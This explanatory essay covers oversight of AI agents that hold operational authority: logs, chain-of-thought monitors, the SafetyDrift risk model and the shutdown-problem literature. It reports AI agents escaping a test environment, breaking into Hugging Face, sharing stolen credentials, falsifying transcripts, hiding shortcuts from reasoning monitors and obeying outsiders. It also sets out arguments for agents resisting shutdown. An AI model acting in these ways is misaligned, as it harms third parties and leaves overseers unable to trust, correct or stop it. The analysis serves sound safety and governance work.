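# Observing, interrupting and governing AI systems that hold operational authority

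## What operational authority is and how an AI agent comes to hold it

An AI agent is an AI model joined to a program that turns the model's output into actions. An agent with access to the right accounts can send a billing complaint and cancel the contract, rather than just explain how to dispute the bill as a chatbot would. A system holds operational authority when a person or organisation permits it to take such actions without approval for each one. Brokers, airlines and government offices have long run programs that act first and report afterwards, but language models allow a single agent to handle a wider range of tasks. One agent can now work through a mailbox, a shop and a ledger in the same afternoon, following instructions written in ordinary English.

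*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that independently pursue complex goals over time, using outside tools, with only limited or intermittent human oversight. It argues that much regulation assumes an AI system is a fixed product whose effects reach the world through a human user, and that agents break this assumption. If no user stands between a system's output and its effect, someone else has to be able to see what the system is doing and stop it when it goes wrong.

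### How output becomes action

A language model produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to a second program that gives it information and carries out its requests. OpenClaw, an open-source example, links a model of the user's choice to messaging channels, stored memory, a scheduler and a set of tools. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw to run a handful of agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them.

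Suppose a building firm has an agent that pays its suppliers, and a timber merchant emails an invoice for €1,840. The agent's program copies the email into the model's input, along with the firm's standing instructions and a list of available tools, one of which makes payments. The model emits a short structured request that names the payment tool and fills in the payee, account number and amount. No money has moved yet. The program checks the request against the firm's rules, which might require that the supplier be on an approved list and that anything above €5,000 wait for the bookkeeper. If the request passes, the program sends the bank an order with a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets the agent use the account. The bank's server checks that the credential is valid and covers this kind of payment, then pays. The program adds the bank's confirmation to the model's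 input, and the model emits its next request, probably to mark the invoice as settled.

The bank checks the credential but not the reasoning behind the payment order, so a forged invoice can go through as smoothly as a real one. The credential limits what the agent can do, and the model's output determines what it does within that limit. If the bank caps each payment at €5,000, an agent that misreads a decimal point cannot send the timber merchant €50,000 in a single payment, but it could still send €5,000 ten times unless the total is also capped.

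Losses inside the limit have already happened. Gardhouse and colleagues recount a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic, an AI developer, had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing stock and setting prices. The agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss. A later version did better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. None of this required a stolen password, because selling, discounting and ordering were the agent's job.

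An agent also does not need a person to start it each time. By default, OpenClaw's program prompts the model every thirty minutes to go through a checklist, and its scheduler can start a task at a set hour. Shapira and colleagues found that in early 2026 scheduled tasks frequently failed to start, people initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to work alone. The consumer products that followed later that year are designed to run unattended.

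### How credentials reach an agent

Credentials vary widely in how much access they give an agent. An owner can give an agent a token that only lets it read a Google calendar, so it can look up a meeting but not move it. By contrast, Shapira and colleagues point out that OpenClaw, when installed on a personal computer, has access by default to all the files, credentials and services on that machine. If the owner's bank password is stored there, the agent may be able to get into the account without the owner ever having decided to allow it.

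Shapira's team avoided this by putting each agent on its own isolated virtual machine. But within that machine, the agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instruction files. The choice of tools also shapes what an agent does with its authority. One agent was under pressure to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client without any robust check that the information was gone.

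Commercial products mostly rely on users connecting accounts one at a time. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September 2026, can also sign in to websites through a password manager. A login usually gives an agent broader access than a token, because it tends to allow whatever the account holder can do on the site. For agents inside companies, OpenAI describes a narrower arrangement in which each deployment starts with one job, such as resolving billing problems, and the agent gets only the system access that job requires.

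### Authority and autonomy

People often confuse an agent's autonomy with its authority, both of which vary in degree. Autonomy is how little a person is involved while the system works, and authority is what the system may do. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) examines what happens when automation has a great deal of both, with the Boeing 737 MAX as its main case.

Boeing had added a system called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pitching up too far. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed, MCAS worked as designed, but on a false reading. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. MCAS was autonomous in that it acted without any request from the crew and, if it paused, came back on five seconds later. Its authority lay in countering the pilots' inputs with twice their strength. Either property could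 have been different without the other. MCAS would have been just as autonomous with hardly any authority if it had only sounded a warning, and requiring a pilot to confirm each movement would have removed most of its autonomy without reducing its authority.

Dekker and Woods use the word "strong" to refer to the authority people delegate to an automated system, and they stress that the people who delegate it may not be the ones who supervise the system. For example, Boeing gave MCAS, the automated flight-control software on the 737 MAX, its authority, but pilots did not know the software existed before the first crash.

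ChatGPT's app settings also separate authority from autonomy. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that the authorisation a user grants at the outside service determines which account ChatGPT can reach and with what permissions. A second setting determines when ChatGPT must ask before using that access. Its options range from "Always ask", which requires approval even for reading, to "Allow all actions", which OpenAI marks as carrying elevated risk and leaves out of the standard account-wide menu. The options in between automatically approve reading or low-risk actions. Switching back to "Always ask" reduces the agent's autonomy but does not revoke its access. To remove that authority, the user has to disconnect the account.

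All four combinations of autonomy and authority occur. An assistant that can only read a calendar, and must ask each time, has little of either. A dot that spends weeks watching apartment listings and reporting what it finds has high autonomy and little authority, provided it cannot sign a lease. An assistant connected to a payment card, whose user must approve every purchase, has considerable authority and little autonomy. The building firm's agent, which pays any approved supplier up to €5,000 without asking, is high on both. It is the only one of the four that holds operational authority in the full sense, though the assistant with the payment card would too if one setting were changed to let it buy without approval.

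Autonomy comes in degrees. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a range from tools that propose an action for a person to approve, through systems that handle defined subtasks or hand control back when something unexpected happens, to systems that run continuously with a human override as the only check. An agent's authority does not necessarily match its degree of autonomy. Shapira and colleagues put their own agents, which had free use of the command line, at the third of six levels, meaning that they could carry out subtasks alone but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them.

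### Agents at work in late 2026

Companies now sell agents with permissions of this kind to the mass market. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its 29 September launch announcement, describes agents called dots that work around the clock on their own cloud computers and connect to more than 4,000 apps. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026); Meta and a startup called Instinct sell rival assistants. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots will soon have their own email addresses. On 2 December OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to the $20 one, and to Europe. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published the same day, states that dots are on by default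 for its large business customers.

How much of this is operational authority depends on which actions need the user's approval. Purchases through Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, need the user's consent. In one of the company's examples, a dot detects that a television has dropped in price since its owner bought it, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request only once the owner agrees. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do on its own. xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, the documentation for a competing agent, describes a more permissive system in which an automatic review checks each action, most actions then run without the user, and the rest wait for approval. According to the same page, an approval governs only the proposed action and does not reverse work already completed. Sellers' descriptions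 like these are good evidence of what an agent is permitted to do, but weaker evidence of how people set the controls.

Inside companies, the pattern began earlier in the year. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced shared agents that prepare reports, write code and answer messages in the cloud while staff are away, under permissions the organisation sets. OpenAI's company deployments now extend to insurance claims and staff IT requests, and the customer decides when the agent needs approval and when a person takes over. Automated trading is the oldest of these uses, and Dekker and Woods count it among the fields where systems with too much authority and too little supervision have caused incidents.

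### Who is involved

Even a simple agent involves several parties. In the case of the building firm, the developer, which EU law calls the provider, is the company that built the model or the agent. The building firm is the deployer, because the agent works under its name and with its permissions. A cloud operator runs the servers. The bookkeeper who gives the agent its tasks is the user. The timber merchant is an affected third party, as is any stranger who receives the merchant's money by mistake, and neither of them agreed to deal with an agent. Regulators are outside this arrangement but have legal powers over parts of it. Under the EU's AI Act, they are the national market surveillance authorities and the European AI Office.

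These roles are not always clearly separated. OpenAI develops both dots and the model behind them and provides the computers they work on, while the subscriber supplies the accounts. Shapira and colleagues also found that some of their agents followed instructions from outsiders who had no authority over them.

Information, like control, is spread unevenly. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps between what model developers, system developers and deployers know. The bank can cancel a token and the cloud operator can shut down a server, but each acts only on its own part of the system. Perez warns that stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

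### Three properties that come apart

Observability is the degree to which people outside a system can tell what it is doing, under whose authority and with what effects, in time to act. A system is interruptible if authorised people can pause, redirect, stop and, where possible, reverse its actions, and it cannot prevent them from doing so. A system is governable if someone has the authority, evidence and technical means to direct, limit or stop it, and is accountable for doing so.

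A system can have one of these without the others. Suppose the building firm rents its agent from a vendor that holds the bank token and sends the firm a record of every payment within a second. Around midnight, the agent starts paying the same invoices repeatedly. The bookkeeper can see each payment go out but can't prevent the next one until the vendor's office opens.

The reverse happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face shut the intruder out but could not tell who was behind the attack. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI could presumably have switched the agents off at any time, but until then it did not know that it needed to.

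In other cases people can see the harm and could end it in practice, but nobody is entitled to. Perez had two AI models classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of harm involving AI. When harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring could have been stopped but weren't, it was mostly because no one had clear legal authority to intervene, even though some practical ability to do so existed. For example, an office may have figures showing that its scoring system is biased, and a way to switch the system off, but no employee with the authority to do it.

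Entitlement alone is not enough. Perez also describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and lay caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him. He died ten days later. Every rider was entitled to press the marked stop button beside them, but none had to answer for not pressing it.

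## Observability: what must be visible before a system can be stopped

The man on the escalator was in plain sight. An agent's actions usually aren't, and nobody can stop what they don't know is happening.

The term "observability" comes from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines by measuring them. A machine is observable if someone who knows how it works can infer its inner state from a finite run of outputs measured by sensors.

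The state of a cart rolling along a track at constant speed consists of two numbers, position and speed. An engineer who measures only position can subtract one reading from the next to get the speed, so the cart is observable. It would not be observable from speed readings alone, because they never reveal where the cart is. In a linear system, the state x has n components and changes by the rule x(t+1) = Ax(t), while the sensors deliver y(t) = Cx(t). The system is observable exactly when the matrix made by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, which means that the readings supply n independent equations for n unknowns. For the cart, measuring position gives the independent rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), while measuring speed gives (0, 1) twice, so the matrix has rank 1 instead of the required 2.

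As with the cart, a large volume of records about an agent is no help if they cover the wrong thing. But nobody has an equation like A that predicts what a language model will do next. The classical definition also accepts any finite delay, whereas a person deciding whether to stop an agent needs the answer before the damage is done. And much of what matters about an agent lies outside it, in bank balances, other people's inboxes and deleted files. So an agent's observability has to cover its authority and its effects, and include a time limit.

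Observability differs from transparency, explainability and monitoring. Transparency concerns what a developer discloses about how it built and tested a system. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a government register in which developers would report a model's size, training data, test results and known risks. A bookkeeper who had read every entry would still not know whether the building firm's agent had paid the timber merchant this morning. Explainability concerns why a system produced a particular output. The bookkeeper can see a payment, and stop the next one, without knowing why the model initiated it. Monitoring is watching a system, and observability determines how much the watcher can learn.

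### What the bookkeeper needs to know

Suppose the bookkeeper notices that €1,840 has gone to an unfamiliar account. The firm may run several agents, so the bookkeeper has to know which one ordered the payment to avoid stopping the wrong one. The bookkeeper also has to know for whom the agent was acting, since it may have taken a stranger's email for an instruction, as some of Shapira's agents did. The firm needs to know which permission the agent used so that it can revoke the right credential.

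The firm must also see both what the agent did and what changed as a result, because the two can differ. If the agent ordered a payment, the bank may have rejected it, or the payment may have gone through and caused a supplier to ship a lorryload of timber. Finally, someone able to act has to learn all this soon enough. If the agent can send €5,000 a minute, each hour of delay can cost the firm €300,000.

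### Logs and identifiers

The basic tool is an action log, which records each request an agent makes, the result and the time. Where the firm keeps the log matters as much as what it contains. Shapira's agents, which could rewrite their own instruction files, could presumably also have rewritten a log stored on the same machine. A log is safer on another system, where the agent's credentials let it add entries but not alter or delete them. A record that someone else makes is better still. The bank records every payment order it receives, regardless of what the agent's own program logs, and the bookkeeper can compare the bank's record with the agent's log.

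If many agents share a credential, a log entry that records only the credential doesn't show which agent acted. In June 2026, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. The company removed the credential from new workloads in July, after agents had misused the service.

Identification is harder between organisations. Hadfield points out that the agents available in mid-2025 needed their users to type in a name and card details for each purchase, so a seller knew whom it was dealing with. A seller has no such assurance with an agent that works alone for days. Hadfield argues that agents in the market will need public, durable and traceable identification. Anyone with a complaint against a company can use its registration to find out where to serve legal papers, without having to track down the shareholders. Anyone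 who deals with an agent could likewise look up the person or business that answers for it. Such a register would work best for agents whose owners want to be found. An agent that uses somebody else's password, as happened at Hugging Face, doesn't present its own registration.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can monitor this text alongside the agent's actions and alert a person when something looks wrong. This may reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that had concluded, mid-attack, that its actions were "arguably unauthorized". A monitor reading the reasoning as the agent wrote it could have flagged that sentence.

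AI monitors can miss misbehaviour. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, twelve only on some runs, and the other 20 never. Inconsistent detection matters because an attack in real use may happen only once. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

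### Alerts on patterns across steps

Some failures are visible only across a sequence of actions. For example, an agent asked to summarise customer feedback might read the customer records, save some notes and send the team an email that contains raw customer data. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor for such sequences. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has opened (five possible values), the most powerful tool it has used (four) and whether its actions can be undone (three). Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". An agent that reads a password is rated "elevated", and if it then irreversibly sends something over the network, the rating becomes "violated".

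To predict violations, the monitor uses a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current level. Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often agents moved from one level to another in a single step and put the frequencies in a matrix P. Raising P to the power h gives the probabilities after h steps. Because actions such as sending an email can't be undone, "violated" is a level that an agent never leaves, so the entry in Pʰ from the agent's current level to "violated" is the probability of a violation within h steps. In communication tasks, an agent at "mild", the second-lowest level, had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% from every level. When the probability passes a set threshold, the monitor can block the action or pause the agent until a person approves.

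For the test, Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, worked through 40 simulated tasks several times each, for a total of 357 runs. The researchers fitted the monitor on 285 runs and tested it on the other 72, of which 38 contained a violation. The monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs.

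These figures probably overstate the monitor's performance. The violation labels came from much the same rules as the monitor's inputs. The type of task also predicted most of the outcomes. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with six of the 157 others. Someone who flagged every communication and data-handling run at the outset would have caught 97% of the violations across the whole collection and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. That is about as good as the monitor, so the test doesn't show that following an agent's steps adds much to knowing the type of task.

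Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent left unsupervised for long enough will commit a violation. This follows from how they built the model, in which risk can build up but a violation never clears. The runs themselves lasted at most 25 steps.

### Two companies, one intrusion

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies had plenty of alerts. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort security signals from across its systems, and a combination of these signals pointed to an intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how staff closed the route in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. They then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the days people would usually have needed. By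 then Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done and that it was an autonomous agent system, but not which model was behind it or whose model it was.

Something besides Hugging Face's defences may have helped end the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that a large share of the agents' runs broke off early on 12 July, but the investigators could not determine why.

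OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent posting to an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a test of the models' hacking abilities, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They took it offline and repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warnings and failed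 to act on them.

Tracing the attack took four days from Hugging Face's announcement, partly because nobody at OpenAI was looking for the source inside the company. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The agents had used third parties' accounts and servers, which hid where they came from. The alert that set off OpenAI's investigation, on 19 July, concerned odd activity in its own systems and had no visible connection to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. People made the link by comparing the two companies' findings, because the agents' activity carried no identifier.

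Hugging Face had shut the agents out of its own systems, but from 13 to 19 July they broke further into OpenAI's. Even after OpenAI knew what had happened, it had trouble finding everything that was running. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version, with little traffic, still in use.

In August, OpenAI announced a new rule, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

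An hour is probably too slow. On 11 July the agents were sharing Hugging Face's internal credentials with one another 26 minutes after first extracting them. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but the company tuned its monitors on this kind of behaviour after the event. The alert of 27 June had already come two weeks before the break-in, so OpenAI needed a rule obliging someone to act on a warning more than it needed an earlier warning.

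### When records mislead

The new rule relies heavily on monitors that read a model's reasoning, which can be a poor guide to what the model is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, shortcut-related language in the reasoning fell by 61%, but features of the model's answers that tend to accompany shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

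A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and training reinforces whichever works. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The reasoning still had some value, since even at the end of the run the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. But anyone counting only the mentions would have concluded that training was fixing the problem.

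Developers also make this mistake by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents give a misleading picture of current models, and that later models trained on their output could partly inherit the habit of obscuring their reasoning. It adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on readable reasoning. By contrast, OpenAI found that the models in the July incident wrote quite openly about trying to deceive the automated grader. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company designs its training to keep models from learning to hide their intentions.

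Action records can mislead too. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both findings can be true if the agents altered the transcripts but not the underlying records, and a company can only check this if it keeps both.

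The volume of records is also a problem. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to review, and they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

This suggests that a record is more trustworthy the less the agent had to do with producing it. The bank's statement is better evidence than the agent program's log, and the log is better evidence than the agent's account of its own reasons. The agent's reasoning is still useful because it may be the only warning before the agent acts, but a chain of thought that shows no problem is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

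### Privacy and confidentiality

A complete log of what the building firm's agent reads includes copies of letters from customers and suppliers who never agreed to have a machine store them a second time. The log may also contain passwords that a thief could use. A firm also has selfish reasons to hesitate to log everything, since logs the law requires it to keep may later serve as evidence against it.

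While responding to the attack, Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack log with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own servers, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in it inside the company.

Trade secrets limit what outside investigators can publish. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but, to protect its intellectual property, let METR publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR paraphrased other passages and reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Under Hadfield's register, developers would similarly disclose details of their models to the government in confidence, as taxpayers disclose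 their finances, so officials would not have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

A firm can also record less. It could log the payee, amount, permission and result of every payment, and keep the related emails in a separate store that staff open only for an investigation. This protects the people who wrote the emails but gives the monitor less information. SafetyDrift's monitor works this way, using the sensitivity of a file and the type of tool without reading the contents. When an agent emailed a summary of customer records, the monitor could not determine whether the agent had first removed the customers' names.

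## Whether an agent will let itself be stopped

Suppose the bookkeeper notices the duplicate payments in time and sends the agent a message telling it to stop. An ordinary program halts when it receives the right signal, but an agent built on a language model receives the message as more text, and the model's next output could be a halt, a question or another payment order.

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio lecture that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Researchers have since asked whether a capable machine would let people turn it off.

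### Why an agent might resist

An agent without a survival instinct may still resist shutdown if it has a goal that it cannot achieve once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines this argument step by step and finds that it needs much more support than it has received.

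The argument assumes that the agent pursues a goal, which is doubtful for language models. Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that a model's output depends on its training and any higher-level instructions as well as the goal in its prompt. Still, developers train agents to finish tasks, and an agent that reliably finishes tasks behaves much as if finishing them were its goal.

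The next step in the argument is that staying on helps with almost any goal. This may be true of each goal on its own, but an agent can have several. If the building firm's agent aims both to clear the invoices and to do what the bookkeeper wants, continuing to run against the bookkeeper's orders helps with the first goal but defeats the second. Thorstad argues that we can't conclude anything about the agent's behaviour until someone specifies its goals and how it weighs them.

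The next step in the argument is to infer that the agent will try to stay on because staying on would be useful to it. This follows only if the agent knows that people can shut it down and has some way to prevent it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI developer DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know it can be shut down and has no way to prevent it, but an agent with a command line and a set of passwords may have both the knowledge and the means.

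Thorstad also examines a mathematical version of this step by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. It assumes that training settles an agent's behaviour only in the situations it met during training, and that all reward functions consistent with that behaviour are equally likely. For any reward function that favours shutting down in a new situation, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces an equally likely function that favours staying on. With enough such states, the chance that the agent prefers to shut down becomes arbitrarily small. Thorstad replies that trained models apply some of what they learned to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a related proof on similar grounds, arguing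 that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about what the agent will do with the values it has.

The argument's final conclusion is that the agent will avoid a shutdown even when someone asks for one. Thorstad counters with the example of a dog that would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to. A request to stop also suggests that a person has seen something wrong, and an agent that cares about the outcome should take that into account.

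Thorstad criticises the claim that AI could cause human extinction. To support that claim, the argument has to show that agents would resist being stopped even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe that ruined most of their own goals too. A firm that wants to stop duplicate payments would have a problem even if its agent ignored only one stop order in a hundred because it had nearly finished the invoices. The argument is a good reason to test for such behaviour but is little help in estimating how common it is.

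### What a learner picks up from interruptions

An agent could also learn to avoid interruptions without any reasoning about its goals. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it back in, so it earns nothing for that trip. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The operator only meant to keep the robot dry, but has taught it to avoid the more important job. A robot that could reach its own stop button might learn in the same way to disable it.

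Orseau and Armstrong start their solution by treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's choices rather than an event in its surroundings. The operator's policy determines the robot's actions for a few steps. Whether the robot learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it updates its estimates.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for learning from rewards. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run reward to expect from taking action a in situation s. After each step, both move the estimate part of the way towards

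r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and γ, a number below 1, discounts future rewards. The algorithms differ in their choice of a′. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate in s′, whether or not the robot goes on to take it. Sarsa uses the action the robot really takes next. So when an operator forces the robot to stand still, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the step that led there, while Q-learning carries on as if the robot had been free to choose.

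The difference can change what the robot does. In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, γ is 0.5 and the robot can either stay in a place where each step earns 0.9 or move to a second place where each step earns 1 but an operator interrupts at least half the time. Without interruptions, the second place is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 and the first is worth 1.8. With interruptions, the second is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa counts the interruptions and avoids the second place, whereas Q-learning still prefers it. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by updating its table during an interruption with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the action the operator imposed.

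These guarantees hold only in the long run, for a robot that keeps trying every action in every situation. Constant interruptions would prevent that, so the proof requires the robot to ignore some presses of the button, though less and less often, and few operators would accept such a button. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether their approach extends to policy-search algorithms, the kind developers mostly use to train language models by reward. Even an agent that has learned nothing from past interruptions may work out from general knowledge what an off switch does.

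### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that knows about its off switch would do best to leave the switch alone. The agent wants whatever its human overseer wants, but is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the overseer, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the overseer to either allow it or switch the agent off.

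Suppose the building firm's agent finds a cheap load of timber from a new supplier. There is a 75% chance that the timber is what the firm needs, in which case the purchase is worth €40, and a 25% chance that it is useless, in which case the firm loses €60. The agent can't tell which, but the bookkeeper can. The agent's options are worth:

- acting: 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 60 = 15
- switching off: 0
- deferring to a bookkeeper who is always right: 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 0 = 30

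Deferring is worth 15 more than acting because the bookkeeper blocks the bad purchase. Now suppose the bookkeeper makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the timber is good or bad. The firm then gets the good purchase with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.75 × 40 × (1 − e) − 0.25 × 60 × e = 30 − 45e

Deferring is worth more than 15 only while e is below one third. It is worth 25.5 with a bookkeeper who is wrong one time in ten, but only 7.5 with one who decides by flipping a coin. In the second case, the agent serves the firm better by going ahead without asking.

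Whether the agent should defer depends on its own confidence as well as the bookkeeper's skill. If the agent is 95% sure that the timber is good, acting is worth 35 and deferring is worth 38 − 41e, so it should defer only if the bookkeeper errs less than about 7% of the time. If it is certain, it gains nothing by asking a perfect bookkeeper, and asking one who might err is worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to an overseer who always chooses correctly is never a mistake, but that an agent certain of the overseer's preferences should defer only if the overseer is always right.

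Sometimes an agent should ignore its overseer. In one of the paper's examples, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the agent estimates the probabilities in the calculation itself. If it overrates its own judgement or underrates the bookkeeper's, it will conclude that it should go ahead in the cases where the firm most needs the switch. Even a well-meaning agent also has less reason to obey a stop if the firm puts an untrained or overworked person in charge of stops.

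Developers can't solve this just by making agents less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also focuses on the balance between the machine's uncertainty and the human's rationality. Giving the overseer better information doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when each side knows things the other doesn't, giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less.

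The game also assumes that the agent can learn what the overseer wants only from the overseer's use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. The biggest assumption is that the agent is trying to serve its overseer, which an overseer who wants to switch it off may have reason to doubt.

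### Proofs and proposals

Thornley's theorems concern an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Under fairly modest conditions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and try to cause one if it prefers a press. The theorems don't assume that the agent shares anyone's aims.

It would help if the agent had no preference about the shutdown button, but Thornley shows that this is hard to combine with usefulness. For example, an agent might discover facts and prefer more to fewer, whether a run ends early or late. If each run yields between zero and five facts, there are 36 ways to pair an early ending with a late one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts with an early ending and three with a late one, it must prefer four with a late ending to three with an early one.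 It can therefore be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs, and in the other 30 or more it has a reason to influence the button. Thornley's last theorem shows that an agent with any patience will sometimes sacrifice part of its goal now to control the button later, and that a more patient agent will sacrifice more.

The theorems assume that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself. Thorstad objects that an agent which cares about people's wishes would mind, at least once someone had asked it to shut down. Thornley doubts that developers could be confident they had trained an aversion to tampering that was general and strong enough to rely on. Thorstad seems right that the theorems don't prove that real agents will resist shutdown. But the theorems do identify what a developer would have to rule out, and nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to do that.

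Thornley's argument also assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes, and Thornley and others have tried to build agents that lack such a complete ranking. Such an agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, so it has no reason to prolong its own run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained such agents in simple games where the player moves around a grid collecting coins. Thorstad argues that these agents give up too much, because when pressing a button would extend the game, they choose at random between the short and long versions, however many more coins the long one offers.

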